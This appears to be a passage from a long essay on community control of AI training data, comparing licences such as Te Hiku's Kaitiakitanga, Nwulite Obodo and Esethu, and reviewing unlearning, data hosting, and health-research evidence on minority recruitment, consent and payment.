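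In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. The true figure may be lower, since OpenAI's paper on Whisper found that much of the audio labelled as Welsh was English that software had misidentified. The Indigenous experts Chandran cites thought such tools could help revive languages, but feared that taking the data without consent would lead to abuse and a distorted picture of their cultures.

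Four members of Te Hiku's team responded to the release in a blog post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They mainly asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something from that data and release it to everyone (quoted in Willison, 2023).

In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell then asked for Whisper to be retrained without Māori. Another user, sanchit-gandhi, replied that only OpenAI could do that, because it had released the models but not the training data. Mahelona said that Te Hiku didn't want the data, but wanted to know what OpenAI had used, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it.

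Te Hiku already had its own licence by then, but OpenAI had never signed it. A community is in a stronger position with preference data. Recordings of its language may have been online for years, but a preference comparison doesn't exist until someone makes it, so the community can settle the terms first. That advantage doesn't apply to ratings and conversations its members have already given a chatbot's maker as ordinary users.

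### Four sets of terms

Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, is a family of licences for its data and tools. African lawyers and data scientists, led by Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, together developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). It inspired the Esethu licence, which the South African laboratory Lelapa AI and its partners describe in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025). In Project Elevate Black Voices, Google funded Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, to record African American English.

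| | Kaitiakitanga | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu | Howard and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Māori language data, models and tools | African datasets, so far one of Dholuo speech | 10 hours of isiXhosa speech | 600 hours of speech from 32 US states |
| **Who may use it** | For the main speech tool, people who sign an agreement and whose aims fit Māori values | Anyone, on terms that depend on their country | Anyone for research; companies by separate contract | Google, and historically Black institutions that apply; others perhaps later |
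| **Who pays** | No price in the licence | Users in high-income countries, in money or in kind | Companies that aren't African | Google, which funds the project |
| **Where the money goes** | Not specified | To whoever provides the dataset | Into making more African language data | Into the project, including up to $599 per participant |
| **Who decides** | Te Hiku | The provider, preferably with the community | The organisations that made the dataset | Howard |

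Te Hiku sets the tightest limits on use. According to Kukutai, users of its speech tool, Papa Reo, sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building Māori language datasets, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* leaves users as guardians of any data they send through the tool. Under the licence for Rongo, Te Hiku's pronunciation app, recordings stay on the learner's phone unless the learner chooses to share them. If they do, Te Hiku Media becomes guardian of the recording and the scores its model gave their pronunciation, and may use both only for purposes that fit its values and the revival of the language. A developer could make annotators the same promise about anything it infers about them, such as a rating of their reliability. But Te Hiku calls the licence a work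 in progress, and a company's lawyers may hesitate to sign terms that could change.

Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, users in any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income get the data free. Everyone else must give the dataset's provider what it asks for before using the data. This could be money, computing power, training or a role in building the system, according to Tarkowski's review for the Mozilla Foundation, *NOODL* (2026). Because the rule depends on a country's income, China's AI companies owed nothing as of April 2026, while a small charity in Portugal would have to offer something.

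There is also confusion over commercial use. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a guide from the Kenyan research centre that helped create the licence, describes limits on the markets where users in developing countries can sell what they make. Tarkowski found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If specialists can read the licence so differently, a developer and a community could easily do the same, so they should define "commercial use" in writing, with examples.

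Esethu has clearer terms about money. Companies that aren't African pay a fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The contract allows the fees to be spent only on creating more datasets, so speakers benefit through paid recording work and don't receive a share of the income.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvesting fees could expand the first dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year. Their stated assumptions don't support this. They assume monthly revenue starts at 1% of the dataset's production cost and grows by 20% a quarter, which adds up to about 16% of that cost over the year. At the original cost per hour, this would pay for fewer than two more hours. The projection must depend on something else, such as much cheaper recording, and a community shouldn't plan around it.

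Of the four agreements, only Howard's has one of the largest AI developers as a partner. According to Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Google provides money and infrastructure and gets a licence to use the data commercially, while Howard recruits the speakers, keeps the recordings and handles licensing. Over 530 people took part, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), and colleges must apply with a specific project. Howard left open whether to admit anyone outside the historically Black institutions, but said it would favour those who share the project's values.

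Howard has lawyers and standing that a volunteer group might lack, so it can say no to Google. But neither partner's announcement specifies what Google is barred from doing with the recordings or mentions any payment linked to later profits. As a university, Howard also can't consent for Black Americans as a whole. A community considering a similar arrangement should ask to see the developer's data licence, since the developer will use the data most.

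### Which models the terms bind

Preference data goes through more steps than speech data, which usually trains a speech model directly. The preference records train a reward model, the reward model's scores train a chatbot, and the chatbot's answers may then train a newer or smaller model. Each step makes it harder to show that the result is based even partly on the community's data.

A community that publishes its comparisons under an open licence may have little power to enforce it. Open licences generally depend on copyright or a similar right, and where there is no such right, nobody needs permission to use the data. The fact that someone preferred one answer over another is probably not protected. In the United States, text written entirely by a machine isn't protected either, and the two machine-written answers make up most of each record. Annotators do have copyright in the questions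 and comments they write, and in the wording of a rule, but a developer can rephrase a rule. European law separately protects some databases that took substantial investment to build.

A signed contract avoids this problem because it binds the developer whether or not copyright applies. Te Hiku's agreement for Papa Reo works this way. But a contract binds only those who sign it. If a vendor leaks the file, the community can probably sue the developer or the vendor, but may have no claim against a stranger who trains a model on it.

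A contract for preference data should name the reward model trained on the data and apply the same limits to it as to the records. Restricting only the records would achieve little, because anyone who has the reward model can score as many answers as they like according to the community's tastes. Te Hiku's licence explicitly protects models derived from its data. Nwulite Obodo's terms cover "Adapted Material", which CIPIT defines as material derived from the dataset and modified in a way that requires the provider's permission. Whether a reward model qualifies therefore depends on whether training one requires permission, which is an unsettled copyright question. Esethu's research terms have a similar weakness because they come from a Creative Commons licence.

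The Nwulite Obodo and Esethu licences both include a share-alike condition, which requires people who adapt the data to release the result on the same terms. This is reasonable for an improved dataset, but applied to a chatbot it could oblige a developer to release its main product because of a few thousand comparisons, and the developer would get its data elsewhere. It is more realistic to attach duties to the chatbot that don't require anyone to trace it back to particular records. The developer could pay a fixed sum before each model it trains on the data, give the community free access, and agree not to sell a version designed to persuade the community's members.

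Te Hiku's ban on using Papa Reo to build Māori datasets comes closest to covering models trained on a chatbot's answers, since it limits what users do with the tool's output. A developer can promise a similar limit on its own future models, and agree to ask the community again before passing its influence on to them. The developer can't promise much about outsiders who copy answers from the web.

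OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. A community that owns its preference data could still break such terms by training its own reward model on it, because the data consists largely of answers from the developer's model. The community's contract with the developer should permit this training.

Sharing the benefits is also harder with preference data. A royalty would require working out how much of a chatbot's income comes from one community's choices, and there is no agreed way to do that. Nwulite Obodo's rule that users must pay before they start avoids this calculation and suits preference data well. Its division by country doesn't suit preference data, because it would give nothing extra to queer or Black people in the United States. A community there could instead charge according to the company's size or the model's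 purpose. Some people consulted about Nwulite Obodo wanted terms that varied by sector, with different conditions for health data.

### Withdrawal and unlearning

If a person withdraws before training, the developer can delete their records so the model never learns from them. But a developer that has removed every link to a name, as privacy advice often recommends, can't tell which records belong to the person asking.

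*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical compromise for a South African speech dataset. The researchers attached a code to each recording and stored the identifying details separately, in encrypted form. For preference data, a community organisation could hold the list that matches codes to people. Someone who wants to withdraw would go to the organisation, which would send the developer only the code.

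Publication makes withdrawal much less effective, because the developer can remove its own copy but not everyone else's. Nwulite Obodo's grant to users in developing countries is also irrevocable, so a community that changes its mind can't recall the data from users who follow the licence's terms. Users who break the terms lose their rights, but regain them if they fix the violation within 30 days. A community that expects to change its mind should avoid open release. Participants should also know the last date they can withdraw before training starts.

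Deleting the records after training only prevents further use, because the model has already changed. Similarly, European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawing it doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful.

One option is to suppress the behaviour. In the Hugging Face discussion, sanchit-gandhi suggested adjusting Whisper so that it could never identify a recording's language as Māori. That would stop Māori transcriptions in one copy of the model, but the model would still have learned from the recordings, and anyone else could use an unadjusted copy. With a chatbot, suppression could make things worse. If people withdrew their judgements about traditional remedies and the developer blocked the subject in response, the grandmother's family would lose a useful answer.

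The most reliable way to remove withdrawn data from a model is to retrain without it. For Whisper, this would mean repeating all of a very large training run. Preference training comes near the end, so a developer that keeps a copy of its model from just before that stage can restart from there. It would still have to repeat the later steps and the safety tests, which few developers would do for one person. A fair compromise is to leave the withdrawn records out of the next model and give a date by which it will replace the current one.

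Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact version in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If someone withdraws, only the model trained on their part needs retraining. With ten equal parts, that is about a tenth of the work, or less if the developer has saved copies during training. This could work well for reward models, which take fairly little compute to train, and a developer could keep a community's records in a separate part. But a chatbot already trained on the old reward model's scores will not change until the developer retrains it.

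Making a large model forget particular data generally requires approximate methods. A common one trains the model to get worse at reproducing the unwanted material while continuing to train it on everything else. Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested several such methods in *TOFU* (2024) by teaching models facts about 200 invented authors and then trying to make them forget some of those facts. None produced a model that behaved like one that had never been trained on that material.

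A model can also appear to have forgotten data that it still retains. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, which first appeared in 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after unlearning designed to also preserve their general abilities. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Methods may have improved since, but a developer would need to show that its own method passes this kind of test.

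These experiments concern facts and passages of text, which researchers can check by asking the model questions. Checking whether a model has forgotten a preference is harder. If one annotator liked answers that ask which plant the grandmother uses, hundreds of others probably did too, so the model would keep asking even after that annotator's influence was completely removed. Honoring one person's withdrawal therefore usually matters more because it respects their choice than because it changes the model. If a whole community withdraws, the model may change noticeably and serve that community worse, and members should be told this before they decide.

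A developer can honestly promise to delete the records it controls, stop using them for new training and leave them out of future models. It should say plainly that the current model will keep what it has learned from them.

### Where the data are kept

A community has more control over data it stores itself than over data someone else has promised to protect. Te Hiku maintains its own platforms, and Mahelona advises communities not to store their data on "free" services such as YouTube and Facebook. Kukutai describes an even more decentralised approach by Āhau, a Māori company whose app lets families record their genealogy. The data stays encrypted on the families' own devices or on a computer that belongs to the kinship group, and Āhau keeps no central database of it.

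A community could hold preference data on its own server or pay a trusted university to do so. Either arrangement would require backups, security updates and someone to answer requests. A badly run local server may be easier to break into than a developer's, and a breach would be serious if the records reveal who is queer. The community should therefore choose a host that is competent as well as trustworthy.

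Controlled access is simpler. The host gives data only to approved applicants for a stated purpose, as Howard does with historically Black colleges. A stricter host lets the developer's staff work on the data inside a locked-down system and inspects whatever they take out. This makes copying difficult, but the host still has to decide whether the developer may take out a reward model.

The community can also have the model trained where the data is. In federated learning, which Google researchers developed around 2016, a central computer sends a model to each place that holds data. Each place trains the model and returns only the changes to it, which the central computer combines. The raw records don't move, but the changes can still reveal things about them. Adding random noise hides individuals better, but Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in 2019 that this kind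 of protection reduced accuracy most for the groups with the least data.

A developer is unlikely to send its best model to a community's server, since the model is its most valuable secret. It could instead send a small open-weight model, which the community would train into a reward model on its own preference data. The developer would submit answers and receive scores without seeing any of the data. The community could charge for each use, refuse certain subjects and switch the service off if the developer broke the terms.

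None of the four projects works like this, and the arrangement would have problems. Training a chatbot takes a huge number of scores, so the server would have to be fast and dependable. The developer could also save the scores and use them to build its own copy of the reward model, so the contract would have to forbid that. Switching off the service wouldn't undo what the chatbot had already learned. Even so, the developer would have to come back for the next model, which gives the community a chance to renegotiate.

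The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* asks students whether the Māori principle of rangatiratanga would have required OpenAI to train on Māori speech using local infrastructure. Under the 2018 principles, data should be stored locally whenever possible, so a developer has a reason to look for a New Zealand data centre first. But American courts may still be able to reach data in a local building owned by an American company, so who holds the encryption keys matters at least as much as where the data is stored.

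### Objections to community control

Enforcement is the weakest part of all these arrangements. Tarkowski doubts whether communities could do much if a company broke Nwulite Obodo's terms, since they would have to monitor what happens to the data for years. Preference data would be even harder to monitor, because outsiders can't normally see what a developer trains on. The people behind Nwulite Obodo reply that outreach and education can prevent many violations. Kukutai makes a similar case for digital labels that communities attach to cultural material. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have labelled recordings of their ancestors that were made in 1890 and are held in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, but well-meaning institutions can learn from them what to do.

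People with justified distrust need a contract that protects them even if the developer acts in bad faith. It should give an outside auditor access to the developer's training logs and set a fixed payment for each breach, because a community would struggle to prove its losses. Regulators can sometimes help too. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with its users' photos, after alleging that the company had deceived those users. A written public promise about preference data might give a regulator similar grounds to act, but it wouldn't help a community whose terms allowed the use.

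Community control also takes time and money. Te Hiku Media warns in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) that its small team can't respond to every request and will put Indigenous communities first. Marivate's survey of work on languages with little data, *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), supports community ownership but accepts that building trust takes a long time and that datasets grow more slowly. A developer could reasonably worry that the model it wants to improve will be obsolete by the time a committee approves the project.

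Some of that delay is intentional, because it gives people time to read the terms. Tarkowski describes the extra contact that Nwulite Obodo requires as a way to make communities visible to companies that would otherwise just download their data. A community can avoid the rest of the delay by approving a class of uses in advance, such as research on health advice, and considering only unusual requests individually. The developer should pay for the committee's time, since the developer created the need for the committee.

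The strongest scientific objection to restricting data is that it slows research, often for people the restrictions are meant to help. Marivate and colleagues point out that researchers in poorer countries find access-restricted datasets hard to obtain. They released Swivuriso, 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially if they give credit. The team includes Okorie, who co-designed Nwulite Obodo, and several people who worked on Esethu, so they evidently don't think restrictive terms suit every dataset.

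Open data can also undercut a restricted dataset. Swivuriso is free and has about 504 hours of isiXhosa, roughly 50 times as much as the first Esethu dataset. Few companies will now pay for the 10 hours in the Esethu dataset unless they need something particular in them.

Supporters of restricted licences reply that open licences aren't neutral either, because a company with plenty of computing power can turn an open dataset into a product long before a local start-up can, and may take the market. Okorie also found that many language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them, and funders in Africa often require data to be released without conditions. This reply is persuasive for speech data, where local firms could build competing products, but weaker for preference data, because few communities could build a rival chatbot. A better reason for them to restrict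 access is that the records may expose people or help someone manipulate them. They could publish a rule set or overall results and withhold the individual choices.

Collective control can limit what people do with their own data. A Māori annotator might want to publish her comparisons, or sell them to a company that her tribe dislikes. Under the Māori principles, individual rights need to be balanced with those of the group, and collective rights will prevail in some contexts. People who have been mistreated by their own leaders may find that alarming.

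The case for collective rights is that individual rights don't protect a group from what companies infer about it. If enough people from a small town share their views on religion, a company can guess the views of neighbours who never had a say. But this justifies community control over the pooled data, not over what each person thinks. A workable contract would let the community decide who can use the full dataset, and let each participant see, copy, publish or withdraw their own answers without the community's permission. The annotator could then sell her own comparisons, but she could not sell anyone else's or present hers as the judgement of her tribe.

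## Recruiting people, and how many take part

Once a community and a developer have agreed on terms, someone still has to recruit people to compare the answers. Distrust can keep people from taking part, but so can old addresses, a dull task and poor pay. The developer may be right to blame low turnout on distrust, but earning people's trust won't fix the other problems.

Suppose a developer invites 2,000 adults from one community to spend an hour comparing pairs of chatbot answers. Its recruiters speak to 1,200 of them, 480 agree to take part, and 360 finish. The developer could truthfully publicize either of two rates. The consent rate, the share of people asked who agree, is 480 out of 1,200, or 40%. The participation rate, the share of everyone invited who completes the task, is 360 out of 2,000, or 18%.

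Researchers who want to measure distrust have to ask people how far they trust the developer, because neither number measures it. The answers may not match what people do. People may take part despite distrusting a developer because they need the money, or decline despite trusting it because they don't have time. Most of the evidence on how stated distrust, consent and participation are related comes from health studies, so it applies to preference data only by analogy.

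### Whether minorities refuse more often

American researchers have often blamed the shortage of Black participants in medical studies on distrust caused by the Tuskegee study. In *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* (2005), Wendler, Kington and colleagues checked that explanation against 20 health studies that reported consent by race or ethnicity, covering the decisions of over 70,000 people.

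| Studies | Minority group | Minority consent rate | Consent rate of non-Hispanic whites | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 interview studies | African Americans | 82.2% | 83.5% | 0.92 (0.84 to 1.02) |
| 3 interview studies | Hispanics | 86.1% | 83.5% | 1.37 (0.94 to 1.98) |
| 10 clinical studies | African Americans | 45.3% | 41.8% | 1.06 (0.78 to 1.45) |
| 10 clinical studies | Hispanics | 55.9% | 41.8% | 1.33 (1.08 to 1.65) |
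| 7 surgical studies | All minorities together | 65.8% | 47.8% | 1.26 (0.89 to 1.77) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of agreeing in two groups. A consent rate of 82.2% means odds of about 4.6 to 1, and 83.5% means about 5.1 to 1, so the ratio is roughly 0.9. A ratio of 1 means the groups were equally willing. Every interval in the table includes 1 except the one for Hispanics in clinical studies, who agreed more often than whites.

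The number of invitations differed far more. CASS, a trial of heart surgery that recruited in the late 1970s, offered places to 2,065 white patients and 30 minority patients. Wendler and colleagues estimate that a proportionate number would have been about 356. They conclude that researchers should invite more people, pick sites they can reach and help with travel and child care, rather than try to change attitudes. In *Why Are Ethnic Minorities Under-Represented in US Research Studies?*, a commentary on the review, Sheikh (2005) places the responsibility on funders, ethics committees and researchers. Sheikh also warns that inviting people properly costs money, for interpreters and translated materials, and suggests recording spoken consent where people come from an oral culture.

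Preference data may have the same problem. Nvidia's annotators for general-purpose questions were mostly in three English-speaking countries, probably because few people elsewhere were invited.

Some of the evidence in the review is weaker than it looks. Wendler and colleagues describe minority patients in CASS as significantly more likely to agree than white patients (43.3% versus 37.1%), but the minority rate comes from 13 of 30 people, far too few to establish a difference. Consent rates also varied a good deal between studies, so the averages can hide studies that Black people tended to avoid and others they tended to join.

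The review's larger limitation is that it counts only people whom somebody had already approached. One of the interview studies included adults only if an interviewer had obtained their basic details at a first visit. Another asked parents for permission to contact a child's doctor after they had answered questions about the child's vaccinations. A person who refused to open the door or pick up the phone would be missing from these figures. The studies are also old and mostly American. In a country that doesn't guarantee health care, joining a trial can be a way to see a doctor, and a developer offers nothing comparable.

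### Counting everyone who was invited

Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research*, kept track of everyone they invited. In the winter of 2020–21, they mailed blood-sampling kits to 882 randomly chosen addresses in Chicago to test for antibodies to the virus that causes Covid-19. People would not learn their results. A letter in the package offered $0, $100 or $500 for a sample, chosen at random.

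| Payment | All households that took part | In majority-white neighbourhoods | In majority non-white neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6.1% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| $100 | 16.8% | 25.9% | 11.3% |
| $500 | 29.1% | 30.0% | 28.7% |

People saw the offer only after opening the package, so the amount can't have affected how many opened it. An earlier version of the paper, *Representation and Hesitancy in Population Health Research* (2023), uses this fact to separate households that the researchers never reached from households that hesitated.

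The simplest calculation assumes that every household that opened the package would take part for $500. This implies that about 30% of households opened it in majority-white neighbourhoods and about 29% in majority non-white ones. At $100, 86% of opened packages produced a sample in majority-white neighbourhoods (25.9 ÷ 30.0), but only 39% did in majority non-white ones (11.3 ÷ 28.7). By this method, hesitancy accounts for 89% of the gap in participation at $0 and 93% at $100. When Dutz and colleagues allowed for people who would refuse even $500, they became less sure how many households they had failed to reach, but hesitancy still explained the gap.

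This is the best evidence against Wendler's reading, since every household had the same chance of an invitation and the gap appeared anyway. But hesitancy includes more than distrust, such as disliking finger pricks or not thinking $100 is worth the time. Dutz and colleagues point to earlier research in which people cited trust and privacy, but they didn't ask their own participants. Only 134 households got the $500 offer, and about 39 of them took part, so the evidence that this offer closed the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap existed.

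A national survey also contradicts Wendler on both invitations and willingness. *Demographic and Health Behavior Factors Associated With Clinical Trial Invitation and Participation* (Williams, Everson and colleagues, 2021) analyses the answers of 3,689 American adults who were asked in 2020 whether they had ever been invited to join a clinical trial. The odds of having been invited were 1.85 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents. Among those invited, 30 of 87 Black respondents took part, compared with 123 of 230 white respondents. After adjustment for age, income and other traits, the odds ratio for taking part, comparing Black with white invitees, was 0.28, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.87, so the true difference could be very large or fairly modest. The figures depend on people's memories. Only 37% of recipients returned the questionnaire, so this survey too may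 have missed the most distrustful people.

The 2020 US census is a much bigger test, because it tried to count everybody. Using a follow-up survey, the Census Bureau estimated in 2022 that the count had missed a net 3.3% of Black residents, 5.0% of Hispanic residents and 5.6% of American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations, while counting 1.6% too many non-Hispanic whites. Distrust of the government probably contributed, especially after it had tried to add a question about citizenship. But the census also missed 2.8% of children under five, who don't fill in forms, and the Bureau found no significant undercount of American Indians living away from reservations. Missing addresses and complicated households evidently matter too, and we can't tell from the totals how much of the undercount each cause explains.

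The way researchers ask may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Many of the people in Wendler's review were patients hearing about a possible treatment, while the Chicago households got a package from strangers and would learn nothing from it. An invitation to compare chatbot answers is more like the Chicago package. A developer should therefore first check that it has invited enough people, and then expect that some communities may still refuse more often than others.

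### Whether distrustful people stay away

Marcella Alsan, an economist and doctor, found with Marianne Wanamaker in 2018 that Black men's mistrust of doctors rose and their use of health care fell after the public learned of the Tuskegee study. In later experiments, Alsan tested whether distrust affects who comes forward and what they then agree to.

The largest of these studies, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani's *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), recruited 1,374 men at 19 Black barbershops and two flea markets in and around Oakland, California. Each man received up to $25, in cash or towards a haircut, for answering a questionnaire that included questions about medical mistrust. He then got a coupon for a free health check at a clinic the researchers had set up. The 707 men who used the coupon received $50 and, if they needed it, a free ride.

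The men who came had expressed almost the same mistrust as those who didn't, with a difference of 0.01 on a scale where the absent men averaged 1.64. But the men who came were much poorer, and about 31% were unemployed, compared with 18% of those who stayed away. Fifty dollars and a ride may have outweighed whatever distrust they felt. Both groups had also agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a stranger in a barbershop, so the most suspicious customers may not have been counted at all.

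At the clinic, a tablet showed each man a photograph of his doctor, chosen at random from six Black and eight non-Black men. He picked the tests he wanted, met the doctor, and could then change his choices. The doctor's race made no significant difference to what the men chose after seeing the photograph, but it did after they met him. By then, 36% of the men with a non-Black doctor wanted the cholesterol test, which needs a drop of blood, and the figure was 26 percentage points higher among men with a Black doctor. The results held when Alsan and colleagues left out the most persuasive Black doctor and the least persuasive non-Black one. They attribute the effect mainly to better communication.

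A developer can learn little from a decent turnout about how people feel towards parts of a project it hasn't told them about. Men in the researchers' focus groups had been afraid of the flu vaccine, so the researchers left it off the advertisement and offered it only on the tablet. When they were offered no payment for the vaccine, about 20% of the men who turned up chose it.

*Guide on Selection of Optimal Motivational Themes* (2026), a survey study about recruiting Black adults to a heart trial, reports that earlier research found that knowledge of the Tuskegee syphilis study deters some people but not others. It gives more weight to the discrimination people experience in health care now, and to their lack of time, money and information. If that is also true of AI, a developer will learn more by asking people about their recent dealings with technology companies than by apologising for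 Tuskegee.

### Why volunteers seem so willing

The closest evidence from AI concerns voice recordings. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed speakers of underrepresented American dialects about speech recognition. More than half of the participants reported that it excluded them culturally, ethnically or racially, and half said they stopped using it when it failed. Yet of the 212 who answered a question about giving voice samples to improve it, 75.5% said yes, 17.9% maybe and 6.6% no.

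Willingness was highest in Miami Beach, at 88.1%, followed by the Gulf Coast at 85.2%, Tucson at 76.0% (of only 25 participants) and Atlanta at 61.9%. Few people refused outright anywhere (4.9% to 8.0%). The cities differed mostly in how many people said maybe, from 4.8% in Miami Beach to 31.0% in Atlanta. The researchers recruited their Atlanta participants at community centres and a conference of Black engineers, and their Miami Beach participants among the students and staff of a university, so the difference may reflect where they recruited as much as the cities themselves.

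All these people had volunteered for a study of speech technology. They had heard about it from an advertisement, a flyer or an acquaintance, and said they used voice technology regularly. Liang and Wassink recruited 494 people and kept the 215 who had the right background and completed nearly all of a long questionnaire. Someone who wanted nothing to do with speech technology, or with researchers, would have dropped out or never replied.

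An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of a community of 1,000 people would give a recording, and 30% of the willing half answer a survey but only 10% of the unwilling half do. The survey then gets answers from 150 willing people and 50 unwilling ones, so it puts willingness at 75% when the true figure is 50%. Nobody knows how strong the effect was in Liang and Wassink's sample, and they don't present their percentages as estimates for whole communities. But a developer that expected three-quarters of a dialect's speakers to say yes would probably find that fewer did.

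People who tell a university researcher they would contribute also haven't yet agreed to be recorded or signed a consent form. One Atlanta participant, who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" when the technology failed, was open to contributing later but expected to be paid. The survey is good evidence that frustration with a product doesn't make people refuse to help improve it, but it doesn't reliably show how many would sign a particular contract.

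### Where to find people

Commercial panels are the quickest source. They keep lists of people who have signed up for paid surveys, and can filter them by age, race or country. *Investigator racial diversity and clinical trial participation* (Alsan, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used one to recruit 323 Black American adults. Each saw a photograph of a Black or white medical researcher and rated their interest in joining a study led by that person. Interest was 12.6% higher when the researcher was Black, partly because participants found Black researchers more trustworthy. The researcher's sex made no difference.

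This measures stated interest in a hypothetical study among people who had already joined a panel. In Oakland, where men chose real tests, a photograph alone did not change their choices. Putting a photograph of a Black person on the invitation would therefore probably do little for a developer's recruitment. Panels also have few members from small communities, and because anyone can sign up, there is often no meaningful count of how many people declined.

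Developers can hire recruiters from the community to talk with prospective participants. In interviews for *More than Just a Number* (2024), Black men spoke favourably of research teams who looked like them, though according to the study there is scant evidence that such teams recruit better. Older Black Americans in the focus groups for *Black American's views on trust* (2025) mentioned shared history and cultural awareness. Developers should give community recruiters the power to make changes, so that when people keep objecting to a clause in the contract, the recruiters can do more than repeat it.

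Project DC-HOPE was a trial of counselling for pregnant women in Washington, DC. Its recruiters, mostly African American women, practised difficult conversations by role-play and approached patients in the waiting rooms of six clinics. *Recruitment and retention of low-income minority women in a behavioral intervention* (El-Khorazaty, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reports that 1,191 of 1,398 eligible women (85%) consented. Of the 1,070 who then enrolled, nearly all of them Black, 849 completed the study.

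The 85% consent rate excludes women lost at an earlier step. The recruiters approached 4,213 women, and 1,300 of them refused or didn't finish the screening questions that determined eligibility. If those women would have qualified at the same rate as the women who finished, about 620 of them were eligible, and counting them lowers the consent rate to about 59%. That is still impressive for a study about smoking, depression and violent partners, but there was no comparison group, so the rate could be due to the recruiters, the clinics or the payments. Consent also ranged from 69% at one clinic to 93% at another.

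DC-HOPE's recruiters never sent participants post, and they asked each woman whether they could leave messages on her answering machine, because a violent partner might find a letter or hear a message. Queer people who aren't out would need the same care. A text message thanking someone for joining a queer AI project could out them, and that could harm them more than anything in the data.

Recruiting at venues is useful when a community has places where it gathers. Liang and Wassink's team put up flyers in laundromats, churches and bookshops, and in Tucson recruited through the Pascua Yaqui Cultural Center. In venue-based sampling, a more careful version, recruiters list places and their opening hours, pick some at random, and count everyone who comes in. The count lets them calculate a participation rate, but only for people who go to those places. A project that recruits at churches will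 miss community members who have left the church, who may have quite different views on what a chatbot should tell their children.

When a community has no shared meeting place, participants can recruit one another. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn published a structured way of doing this, respondent-driven sampling, in 1997. The researcher picks a few members of the community and gives each of them numbered coupons, often three, to pass to others they know. Each new participant gets coupons too. People receive one payment for taking part and another for each person they bring in. Limiting the coupons stops a few popular people from supplying the whole sample, and numbering them lets the researcher trace who recruited whom without anyone writing down a name.

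People with many acquaintances are still more likely to receive a coupon. Erik Volz and Heckathorn proposed a correction in 2008, which asks each participant how many members of the community they know and counts each person in inverse proportion to that number:

estimated share = (sum of 1/d over people who gave the answer) ÷ (sum of 1/d over everyone)

Here d is the number of community members a person knows. Suppose two participants prefer answer B and know 10 members each, while two others prefer answer A and know 40 each. The plain share for B is 50%. With the correction, B's supporters count for 2/10 and A's for 2/40, so the estimate for B is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 80%. A correction this strong depends heavily on people being able to count the members they know. It also assumes that they pass on coupons roughly at random, but in practice people tend to ask friends who agree with them.

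Nicky McCreesh and colleagues tested referral chains in 2012 in rural Uganda, among 2,402 male heads of household on whom researchers already had data. The chains reached 927 of them and produced a fairly representative sample, though with too few younger and better-off men. Statistical corrections brought only about a third of the estimates closer to the truth. So a developer can use referral chains to reach people, but shouldn't rely on the corrections to make the sample representative.

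A referral chain also creates a partial map of who knows whom in a community that may be hiding. The developer should leave the coupon records with a community organisation and have it destroy the links once it has paid people. Paying people to recruit their friends can also put pressure on those friends, so each newcomer needs a private chance to say no without costing the recruiter any money.

### Payment and undue pressure

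Payment reliably brings in more people, but not always from the groups that are underrepresented. In Chicago, the $100 offer nearly tripled participation overall, but the gap between majority-white and majority non-white neighbourhoods grew from 4.5 to 14.6 percentage points, and only the $500 offer closed it. A developer that offers everyone a moderate sum could therefore get a larger but more skewed sample. Atchison (2025) found that paying people who completed an online survey and returned a swab test raised participation most among younger people, and suggests using payments selectively.

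There is an argument for offering more to groups that are harder to recruit, even though it can look unfair. Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues argue in *Representation and Extrapolation* (2024) that people who have gained more from past medical research cost less to enrol now, so trials keep enrolling the same groups. If AI works the same way, a developer with a fixed budget per person will keep recruiting the people its models already serve well. The developer can avoid paying participants different hourly rates by spending the extra money on evening sessions, child care and interpreters.

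Research ethicists have long worried that large payments lead people to accept risks against their better judgement. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021) by randomly varying the payment for joining two real trials. In a trial on giving up smoking, 22% joined when offered no payment, 36% when offered $200 and 47% when offered $500. Payment made little difference in the other trial. They did not find in either trial that money made people less attentive to the risks, or that it worked mainly on the poor.

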